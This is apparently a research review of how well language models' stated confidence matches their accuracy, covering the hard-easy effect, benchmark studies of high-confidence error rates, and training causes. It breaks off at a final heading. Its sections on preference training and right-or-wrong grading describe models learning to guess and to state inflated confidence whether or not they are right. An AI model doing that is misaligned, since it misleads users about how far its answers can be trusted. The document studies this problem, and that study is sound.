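Suppose a person's private judgments are perfectly calibrated and always either 70 or 90 percent, but one time in four the person states the other number by mistake. On a hard test, the private judgment is 70 percent for 1,800 questions and 90 percent for 200. The person states 90 percent for 450 of the 1,800 and 150 of the 200. Of these 600 answers, 315 plus 135 are right, so 25 percent are wrong. On an easy test with the proportions reversed, the person states 90 percent 1,400 times, and only about 11 percent of those answers are wrong. The mistakes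 produce a hard-easy effect, with average confidence four points above accuracy on the hard test and four points below it on the easy one, even though the private judgments are unbiased.

Juslin and colleagues give further reasons why people can appear overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. At the ends of the confidence scale, errors can go in only one direction, since someone who is certain can't err upwards. The usual analysis also plots confidence minus accuracy against accuracy, so any error in measuring accuracy affects both axes. Suppose four groups all have a true accuracy of 75 percent and a confidence of 75 percent, but by chance two score 70 percent and two score 80 percent. The groups that scored 70 percent will look overconfident on a hard test, and the other two will look underconfident on an easy test.

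Juslin and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect remains without these problems, using 17 data sets from their own laboratory. In the original data, a 10-point rise in accuracy went with a 6.3-point fall in overconfidence. They modelled the slips people make in using the scale and removed the part of the effect that these slips produce at its ends. They also split the questions in each data set in two, measuring accuracy on one part and overconfidence on the other so that the same error could not affect both measures. With both corrections, the fall in overconfidence shrank to 2.0 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They advise caution about the 2.0 figure because each correction rests on its own assumptions, but either correction alone removed about a third of the effect.

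This is a serious challenge to the idea that people have a built-in bias toward overconfidence, but less of a challenge to the claim that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment avoids the problem of measuring accuracy twice, because they sorted the questions before anyone answered them. They also accepted a statistical reading of the effect, describing it as a form of regression to the mean, the tendency of one quantity to be less extreme than another with which it is imperfectly correlated. Juslin and colleagues accept that one kind of regression is more than an artefact of measurement. If true confidence and true accuracy are only loosely related across subjects, people will keep being overconfident on the hard subjects, however many questions the researchers ask.

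Chance errors in measuring accuracy also matter less for language models, which can answer thousands of questions. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is about 1.4 points, far too small to produce a 20-point gap. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess ages at death and took the true probabilities from life tables. Even so, average confidence rose by only 46 points while the chance of being right rose by 82. They too consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation.

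The explanation for the overconfidence doesn't change how many answers are wrong. In the example of the person who slips, 150 of the 600 answers at 90 percent are wrong even though the private judgments were perfect, because the user sees only the stated numbers. A correction that recovers what the person "really" believed removes the overconfidence from the analysis, but the 150 answers are still wrong. Noise, bias and poor knowledge affect the formula for the high-confidence error rate only through $a$, $h_1$ and $h_0$.

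Luck in a small test, by contrast, doesn't carry over to new answers. If a company tests a model on 20 tasks with 50 questions each and picks the task with the worst result, part of that result is probably bad luck, and the error rate on the next 50 questions from that task will tend to be lower.

The choice of questions can also exaggerate overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results on questions that researchers had selected with 35 on questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Average confidence was 73 percent in both, but accuracy was 64 percent on the selected questions and 72 percent on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on the former and 1 on the latter. Difficulty explained only part of this difference. Among hard sets matched at 65 percent accuracy, overconfidence was still 10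 points on selected questions and 5 on random ones. For the same reason, an AI benchmark whose makers look for questions that models get wrong could overstate the high-confidence error rate on everyday questions.

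## Benchmark studies of high-confidence answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so it is the easiest place to check how often a model is wrong when it says it is 90 percent sure. Most published studies report task accuracy, average stated confidence and expected calibration error (ECE), sometimes with a plot of accuracy by confidence bin. They don't report how many answers were in the high-confidence band or how many of those were wrong. In a few cases, the averages are still enough to limit the high-confidence error rate to a fairly narrow range.

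### Models of 2023 and earlier

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 on eight question sets covering arithmetic, dates, law, business ethics and other subjects. In their basic prompt, they asked for an answer and a confidence, which they defined as how likely the answer was to be true. Most confidences fell between 80 and 100 percent, typically in multiples of 5. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence.

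Accuracy varied far more than confidence did. The average ECE was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.461 for Vicuna and 0.436 for LLaMA 2. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-3's ECE reached 0.827. With confidence that high, more than four in five of its answers must have been wrong. GPT-4 did much better, but its ECE ranged from 0.085 on business ethics to 0.310 on GSM8K.

The study contains one direct figure for the high-confidence band, a 6.4 percent error rate for GPT-4 on the GSM8K problems. When the prompt told GPT-4 to work step by step, it gave 100 percent confidence to every answer and got 93.6 percent right. With the basic prompt, its ECE of 0.310 on the same problems implies that at least 31 percent of its answers were wrong. The improvement came from better arithmetic. A user who expected the basic prompt's error rate would have been far too pessimistic about answers to the step-by-step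 prompt.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analyses and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. Overall, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time.

For most of the sets, the prompt asked the model to reason briefly before answering. On true-or-false questions it then stated one probability. On multiple-choice questions it gave a probability for every option, and the researchers took the option with the highest one as its answer. They kept only questions to which all 11 models had given a usable response, which cut the set of logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, from 230 to 86. The averages in this table come from the published results for each model:

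| Question set | Questions | Right answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| SAT reading passages | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| LSAT logic | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% |

A simple average of the six rows gives 80 percent confidence and 73 percent accuracy. Both figures depend on how one combines the sets, but the gap between them is similar.

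On the science and reading questions, 10 of the 11 models were underconfident. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested. On the reading questions, the stated confidence of OpenAI's o3 averaged 75.6 percent, but it got 97.7 percent right. Someone who rechecked every answer with a stated confidence below 90 percent would have spent a lot of time confirming correct ones.

The LSAT average combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95 to 97 percent of the questions right and stated an average confidence of 94 percent. The other seven models got only 37 percent right but stated 78 percent confidence. All of the overconfidence came from those seven, though every model answered the same questions. How hard a set of questions is depends on the model, so an error rate measured on a weaker model can be badly wrong for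 a stronger one.

In the HaluEval test, the researchers showed each model a question and a ready-made answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About 52.1 percent of the answers were correct, and the rest were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 95.7 percent confidence, whereas o3 averaged 53.8 percent. The test measures how well a model detects false answers under a misleading prompt, so it is weak evidence about a model's confidence in answers it has produced itself.

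### From average confidence to the band

Michael and colleagues plot the accuracy in each confidence bin without printing the numbers, but a very high average confidence reveals roughly how many answers were in the band. Let $C$ be the average confidence over all answers and $w$ the share of answers in the band. No answer in the band can exceed 100 percent, and every answer outside it is below 90, so

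$$C \le w + 0.9\,(1-w), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad w \ge 10\,C - 9$$

On BoolQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 99.35 percent, so at least 93.5 percent of its answers were in the high-confidence band. It got 84.9 percent of all questions right. By the limits in the previous section, its high-confidence error rate was between 9 and 16 percent. That is higher than a calibrated model's rate, but lower than the 20 to 30 percent the rule of thumb predicts.

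The true error rate may be lower still, because some BoolQ questions are probably ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. That would explain why eight of the 11 models scored between 83 and 86 percent on BoolQ, even though their scores on the LSAT questions ranged from near 35 percent to above 95.

The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 an error rate of 2 to 5 percent on the LSAT questions, although that is only four mistakes in 86 questions. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an error rate of at most 4.4 percent on the science questions.

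An average confidence below 90 percent doesn't set such a limit. GPT-4o's stated confidence on the LSAT questions averaged 85.6 percent, and it got 36 percent right. For its high-confidence error rate to be 30 percent or less, a right answer would have had to be more than four times as likely as a wrong one to fall in the band. That is possible but unlikely given an ECE of 0.50, so the true rate was probably well above the rule's range.

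### Guessing when someone will die

LSAT questions and science trivia differ in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and may also give an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has reached 80, but guessing within one year is nearly hopeless when the person's current age is unknown.

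United States life tables give the true probability that a guess $g$ is within $r$ years:

$$P = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\, q_i$$

$S_i$ is the probability that the person lives to age $i$, given their sex and current age, and $q_i$ is the probability that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The best possible guesses would be right only 56.8 percent of the time on average.

At the one-year margin, the models' stated probability was 34.2 percent, but the true probability was 9.6 percent. At the 20-year margin, the stated probability was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent. The models therefore showed the hard-easy effect, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even though all the questions were of one kind.

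On LifeEval, 10 of the 11 models had an accuracy of 53 to 55 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B had 48 percent. Average confidence varied much more, from 49.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.8 percent for Claude Haiku 3. This makes LifeEval unusually good for comparing calibration, because a model can't look better calibrated on it just by knowing more.

Michael and colleagues measured how well each model adjusted to difficulty by calculating how fast its overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it stated about the same confidence regardless of difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. Subtracting the slope from 1 gives roughly the sensitivity that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured in people. On that scale, the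 five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged about 0.83. The other six averaged 0.27, compared with 0.37 for the untrained people.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, the researchers found strong signs of specific table values in about 71 percent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But memorization alone doesn't explain the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because the researchers found almost no such signs in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose slopes of 0.18 and 0.33 were still far below the non-reasoning models' average of 0.73.

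The wording of a LifeEval question includes the margin, which indicates how hard the question is, while trivia questions give no such clue. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly calibrated on LifeEval, with an average stated confidence of 53.4 percent against a true figure of 53.8 percent, but on BoolQ its confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 14 percentage points. A model that adjusts its confidence well to a stated margin may therefore still be overconfident on ordinary questions that are too hard for it.

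### One model, four error rates

Ghosh and Panday found the largest differences within a single model. They collected 24,000 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2, using 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and TriviaQA (trivia with free-text answers). They asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 (completely uncertain) to 100 (absolutely certain), and ran all of them with extended thinking on.

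Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 97.9 percent confidence, high enough for the limits to be informative:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Smallest possible share in band | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 88.3% | 99.5% | 95% | 7–12% |
| HellaSwag | 76.0% | 95.8% | 58% | 0–41% |
| MMLU | 62.0% | 96.9% | 69% | 10–55% |
| TriviaQA | 57.2% | 99.5% | 95% | 40–45% |

The ranges for HellaSwag and MMLU are too wide to test the rule of thumb. On ARC and TriviaQA, the model stated the same average confidence, but its high-confidence answers were at least three times as likely to be wrong on TriviaQA. The rule overstates the error rate on ARC and understates it on TriviaQA. Some of the TriviaQA errors may be grading mistakes like those Meyer and colleagues found, but even if a quarter of the answers marked wrong were correct, the error rate would still be about 30 percent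 or more.

These limits can't be extended to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 because some of their published figures are impossible. If every confidence lies between 0 and 100 and the average is $m$, the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 99.5, the maximum is about 7, but Ghosh and Panday report 16.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the maximum is about 35, but they report 41.0. Either some recorded confidences were off the scale or the calculation was wrong. Because the 41.0 is impossible, it isn't evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, although Ghosh and Panday interpret it that way.

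The study's most dramatic result needs similar caution. The paper warns that a 90 percent confidence threshold offers no protection when only 24 percent of answers at that level are correct, which would be a high-confidence error rate of 76 percent. The paper doesn't name the model there, but the figure almost certainly refers to Kimi K2, which got 23.3 percent of all questions right. Kimi K2 scored 6.6 percent on HellaSwag, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the scoring program probably misread many of its answers.

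Ghosh and Panday compare their findings to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves most. With only four models, the comparison depends largely on Kimi K2. Among the other three, Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had a lower expected calibration error. The hard-easy effect is also enough to explain why Kimi K2, which had the fewest right answers, was the most overconfident.

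### Private questions for newer models

Models may have seen public benchmark questions during training. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided this problem in ConfidenceBench (July 2026) by writing 200 new four-option questions and keeping them private. The questions fall into four groups of 50. One group includes a question about where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another requires precise arithmetic, a third requires identifying a particular word in a well-known book, and the last covers facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

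The prompt gave examples of how to use the confidence scale: 100 for complete certainty, 50 for a coin flip and 25 for a random guess among the four options. Each of 15 models answered every question three times. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best Brier score, had an ECE of 0.069. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a lower ECE than any model, 0.053.

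GPT-5 at the standard setting got 76.6 percent of the questions right. If it had stated at least 90 percent confidence in every answer, its high-confidence error rate would have been 23 percent, as the rule of thumb predicts. But the models generally gave about 25 percent confidence on questions that nobody could answer, which kept many of their wrong guesses out of the band of answers at 90 percent or above. If at least half of GPT-5's answers were in that band, with an average confidence of 94 percent, then its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 means its high-confidence error rate was at most about 19 percent. That maximum assumes all of the calibration error lies in the band, and it is still slightly below the rule's range.

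With 200 questions per run, chance also raises ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its answers evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold 20 answers, and random variation alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07. The figure is lower if most answers fall in a few bins, but the best models and the human volunteer scored close to the level at which ECE can't distinguish miscalibration from chance. Scores of 0.067 and 0.069 don't establish which of two models is better calibrated.

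Refusals make a few models look better calibrated than they are. When a model gave no usable answer, for example by declining to reproduce copyrighted text, the researchers recorded a random option at 25 percent confidence. Such entries are perfectly calibrated on average. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7 percent of the time, and those entries improved its ECE without reflecting its judgement. Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused.

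Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the clearest case of severe overconfidence among the newer models. Nearly all of its confidences were either close to 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent, and it got 55.3 percent of the questions right. If answers in the upper group averaged 97 percent confidence and 30 percent of those in the lower group were right, the published accuracy and ECE imply that about 88 percent of all answers were in the upper group and about 41 percent of those were wrong. Other plausible assumptions change this error rate by only a few points. The estimate covers all answers with at least 80 percent confidence, so the error rate in the high-confidence band could be somewhat different, but nothing suggests that it was as low as 20 percent.

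Expected calibration error (ECE) reveals this problem only because Flash-Lite's score is so extreme. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* introduces a score for how useful a model's stated confidence is for making decisions. In its tests, models with similar ECEs sometimes had very different scores on this new measure because some made more errors at very high confidence.

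### Whether reasoning models are more trustworthy

LifeEval suggests that reasoning models adjust their confidence better than other models do. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, which tested a much larger group of 80 models. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and asked for a short step-by-step analysis, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, they discarded 17 percent of responses because a program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them.

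In one comparison, reasoning models had lower expected calibration error (ECE) on average, and their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence when that confidence was high. But much of the improvement in calibration across models can come from higher accuracy. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average stated confidence. For DeepSeek's chat model, this sum is 78.4 plus 11.2, or 89.6 percent, and for its reasoning model it is 84.6 plus 5.5, or 90.1 percent. If both models were overconfident at every level, they stated nearly the same average confidence, and the reasoning model was better calibrated because it got more questions right.

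The pattern is even clearer in Qwen3, a family of open models. Tao and colleagues found that larger models give more reliable estimates of their uncertainty. Across the seven Qwen3 models in one comparison, accuracy rose from 24.8 percent for the smallest to 69.7 percent for the largest, and ECE fell from 0.663 to 0.228. But accuracy plus ECE stayed between 90 and 93 percent for all seven. The larger models apparently stated about the same confidence as the small ones but were right more often. They were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.53 to 0.69.

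A model that has become more accurate but not better calibrated will be just as overconfident as before on a new task whose questions are hard for it.

Tao and colleagues don't give error rates for answers with 90 percent confidence or more, but their accuracy figures set an upper limit. If right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to receive that much confidence, the error rate among high-confidence answers can't exceed the error rate on the whole task. On MMLU-Pro, the limit is 15 percent for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 21 percent for GPT-4.1. The second figure just reaches the rule's range. For Claude 3 Haiku, which got 42.1 percent of the questions right, the limit is 58 percent, and its ECE of 0.498 suggests that the actual rate was high.

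Tao and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. On all three measures, models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. If a model is equally accurate in physics and history, its 90 percent confidence should therefore be more reliable on a physics question.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models often stated confidence above 85 percent even when wrong. Calibration was poorest on the hard benchmarks, while high accuracy on easier ones tended to hide the overconfidence.

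Mei and colleagues also tested reasoning models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. With more reasoning, the models became more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. This doesn't necessarily contradict Michael and Tao, who mostly compared reasoning models with other models. A reasoning model may be better calibrated than models that don't reason, yet become less calibrated when it reasons for longer.

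A model can become more confident in its wrong answers without raising the error rate in the high-confidence band. Suppose extra reasoning raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent. At the same time, 90 percent of wrong answers now fall in the band, up from 70, and 95 percent of right answers do, up from 90. The error rate in the band then falls from 25 to 19 percent, because the model gives fewer wrong answers overall. The remaining mistakes are harder to spot, though, since 90 percent of them now carry high confidence. Without the accuracy gain, the same change in confidence would have raised the error rate in the band to 29 percent.

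In a small test for ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three reasoning settings. ECE was 0.078 at low, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high. Repeated runs varied enough to account for these differences, so the test does not show that longer reasoning improves or worsens calibration.

### How old the tested models are

New models come out while researchers are writing up benchmark studies, so the published results cover older ones. Mei and colleagues tested four models released between December 2024 and February 2025, but their paper appeared in March 2026, and by October 2026 the models were 20 to 22 months old. Michael and colleagues tested models of similar age, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. ConfidenceBench is the most current of these studies and includes Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it predates Claude Opus 5.5, Claude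 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

ConfidenceBench shows some improvement from one version to the next. ECE fell from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If that continued, current flagship models would have lower high-confidence error rates on the same questions than the models in these studies. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models can't be assumed to be better. People also give stronger models harder work, and a low error rate on last year's questions may not carry over to it.

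The table gives the best available figure for each study's high-confidence band. Only the GPT-4 and Kimi K2 figures are direct measurements, and the Kimi K2 figure is doubtful. The others are limits or estimates based on published averages.

| Study | Model and task | Task accuracy | High-confidence error rate or nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4, school arithmetic, step by step | 93.6% | 6.4% |
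| Michael and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, LSAT logic | 95.3% | 2–5% |
| Michael and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, BoolQ | 84.9% | 9–16% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4o, LSAT logic | 36.0% | Averages only: 85.6% stated confidence |
| Ghosh and Panday | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ARC | 88.3% | 7–12% |
| Ghosh and Panday | Gemini 2.5 Flash, TriviaQA | 57.2% | 40–45% |
| Ghosh and Panday | Probably Kimi K2, four benchmarks | 23.3% | 76%, doubtful because of likely scoring faults |
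| Tao and colleagues | DeepSeek reasoning model, MMLU-Pro | 84.6% | At most 15%, if right answers reach the band at least as often as wrong ones |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 79.1% | At most 21%, on the same condition |
| Mei and colleagues | Four reasoning models, five benchmarks | Varies | Wrong answers often above 85% confidence |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | GPT-5 at standard setting, ConfidenceBench | 76.6% | At most about 19%, if half of its answers are in the band |
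| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ConfidenceBench | 55.3% | About 41%, estimated for confidences of 80–100% |

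## Experiments on training and on how confidence is asked for

A published error rate usually comes from one version of a model and one prompt, and another prompt can change the rate even if every answer stays the same. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 95 percent confidence to 500 answers, of which 40 are wrong, 90 percent to 300, of which 90 are wrong, and 70 percent to 200, of which 100 are wrong. Of the 800 answers given at least 90 percent confidence, 130 are wrong, an error rate of 16 percent. If a different wording of the prompt lowers every confidence figure by five points, only the first 500 answers still reach 90 percent, and the error rate falls to 8 percent. If a third wording raises every figure to at least 90 percent, the error rate is 23 percent, the only one of the three that fits the rule of thumb.

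Training moves the numbers too. Most experiments on the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot found that it moves them up.

### How preference training rewards high numbers

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and at this stage its token probabilities tend to be well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the training penalty, which is larger when the model gives lower probability to the text that actually follows. If the model gave too much probability to a whole group of statements, scaling that probability down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the excess. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this first stage and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

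Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of replies and marking the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. For a prompt $x$ with preferred reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The quantity is small when the preferred reply scores much higher. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody in this process compares a stated confidence with the outcome. If the reward model scores "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 2" after the same answer, the language model learns to write 9, whether or not the answer is right.

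Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of preferred and rejected replies from a standard test set and attached random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When they gave one reward model, ArmoRM, two copies of a preferred reply that differed only in the score, it favoured the high-confidence copy 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy 89 times. It also favoured high confidence on the rejected replies, by 2,598 to 374, even though those replies are less likely to be good. When the researchers attached high confidence to each rejected reply and low confidence to each preferred one, the share of pairs in which ArmoRM chose the rejected reply rose from 8 to 59 percent.

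The bias varies between models. Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained directly on preferences that can also score replies, favoured the more confident reply in about 60 percent of pairs that differed only in stated confidence. Leng and colleagues also tested two small open models on a set of common-sense questions before and after preference training. The models used more of the confidence scale before training than after it, when they rated most of their answers near the top.

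One remedy is to train the reward model further on pairs that favor high confidence in good replies and low confidence in bad ones. On GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, this cut the ECE of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by 6.44 points on a 100-point scale and raised accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with ordinary preference training. If the model was overconfident at every level under both kinds of training, its average stated confidence fell by only about 3.7 points, and the rest of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy.

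### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues identify the way developers grade models as another cause. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so guessing raises the expected score even when $p$ is tiny. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who train and select models for high benchmark scores will tend to get models that guess, much as students do in exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

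This kind of grading explains why models give wrong answers to questions they could have declined. It explains their stated confidence less well, because a wrong answer scores zero whether the model says it is 40 or 95 percent sure. Something else must push the stated confidence up, such as the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

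$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right would expect to lose two points by answering, so it should decline. A model that followed this rule perfectly would be wrong on fewer than 10 percent of the questions it chose to answer, without having to state a number at all. The paper makes the case with theory and a review of benchmarks, so how well a model trained this way would do remains an open question.

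### Rewarding the right number

Developers can also reward the stated number directly. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, one such reward is

$$z - (c - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer, so writing 95 percent on every answer no longer pays.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows why this can still fail. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the model produces. Before this training, three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of their replies, wrong answers included, so there were few low values, such as 0.3, to reinforce. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with this reward lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on the harder of two mathematics sets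 than on the easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

One remedy is a preliminary round of training on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. The target for each example is the average of the model's success rate on the question over 50 attempts and the result of that particular attempt, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 30 percent of the time, a right attempt gets a target of 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15, so the targets still average 0.30 across all attempts. Across 16 benchmarks, this preliminary round improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

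### More confidence in the model's own answers

Chatbots go through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and includes preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of this tuning on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It compared each model's original text predictor with the tuned version on MMLU, with and without the chat template, which is the set of markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

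In the token-probability results, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template raised ECE further, to 0.22. ECE was higher when the models stated their confidence as a percentage, averaging 0.39 before tuning, 0.55 after it and 0.61 with the template. These figures look worse than those of ordinary benchmark studies partly because the models rated all four options of every question, three of which are always wrong.

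Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models are overconfident partly because they are rating their own answers. They showed each model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the model's own turn and once in the user's turn, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On a percentage scale, the models were on average 18 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. On a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was almost 27 points, reported in the abstract as "up to 26%".

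The effect varied widely between models. On the percentage scale, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for which the effect was 11 points on the percentage scale and 22 on the worded one. In their HaluEval test, Michael and colleagues told models that ready-made answers were their own, which may have raised some of the confidences they measured.

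The effect suggests that users could copy the model's answer into a new message, present it as their own, and then ask the model how confident it is in that answer. On MMLU this lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average for the six open models and by 0.09 for GPT-5.2. But with three wrong options for each right one, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. On questions without options, ECE fell less, by 0.15 on an open-ended version of MMLU, 0.08 on school arithmetic and 0.06 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. If a model is already underconfident on an easy task, this method would make its calibration worse.

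The change also does little to identify wrong answers, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear difference in how confidence behaved for right and wrong ones. Kim and Kang also found that confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones when they placed various answers in the model's own turn and asked for a probability. Right answers got only 5.6 points more than plausible wrong ones, and in 46 percent of pairs the two got the same number. The form of a right answer made a larger difference, with the benchmark's standard version getting 15 points more than an accepted alternative.

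### Accuracy and confidence inside the network

A model might give poor confidence estimates because it has no usable information about its accuracy, or because it has that information but the number it writes doesn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the second explanation. Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and search for a direction along which some property, such as accuracy, increases.

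Miao and Ungar studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They recorded activations while a model answered questions without mentioning confidence, and measured its accuracy on each question over 50 attempts. In the Qwen model, the activations' position along a single direction had a correlation of 0.80 with this accuracy. A second direction predicted the confidence the model stated when asked. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. So the activations contained information about accuracy, but the stated confidence depended on something nearly unrelated to it. The accuracy direction may partly reflect a question's topic or format rather than the model's judgement of its particular answer.

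The similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to +0.26 when the model only rated how likely it was to answer correctly, but was negative at every layer, reaching −0.63, when the model answered and rated itself in the same reply. These extremes come from different layers, so the gap between them overstates the change at any one layer, but the sign still reversed. Miao and Ungar therefore had the model state its confidence in a separate run and shifted its activations so that the stated number matched the internal estimate of accuracy. Calibration improved four- to sevenfold. The method requires access to the network's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

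*Wired for Overconfidence* identifies components inside a small Qwen model that inflate its stated confidence. When the researchers repeated the search with three other wordings of the confidence question, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?", six to eight of the top ten components were the same each time. The inflated confidence in this model is therefore unlikely to result from one particular wording.

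### Stated confidence against token probabilities

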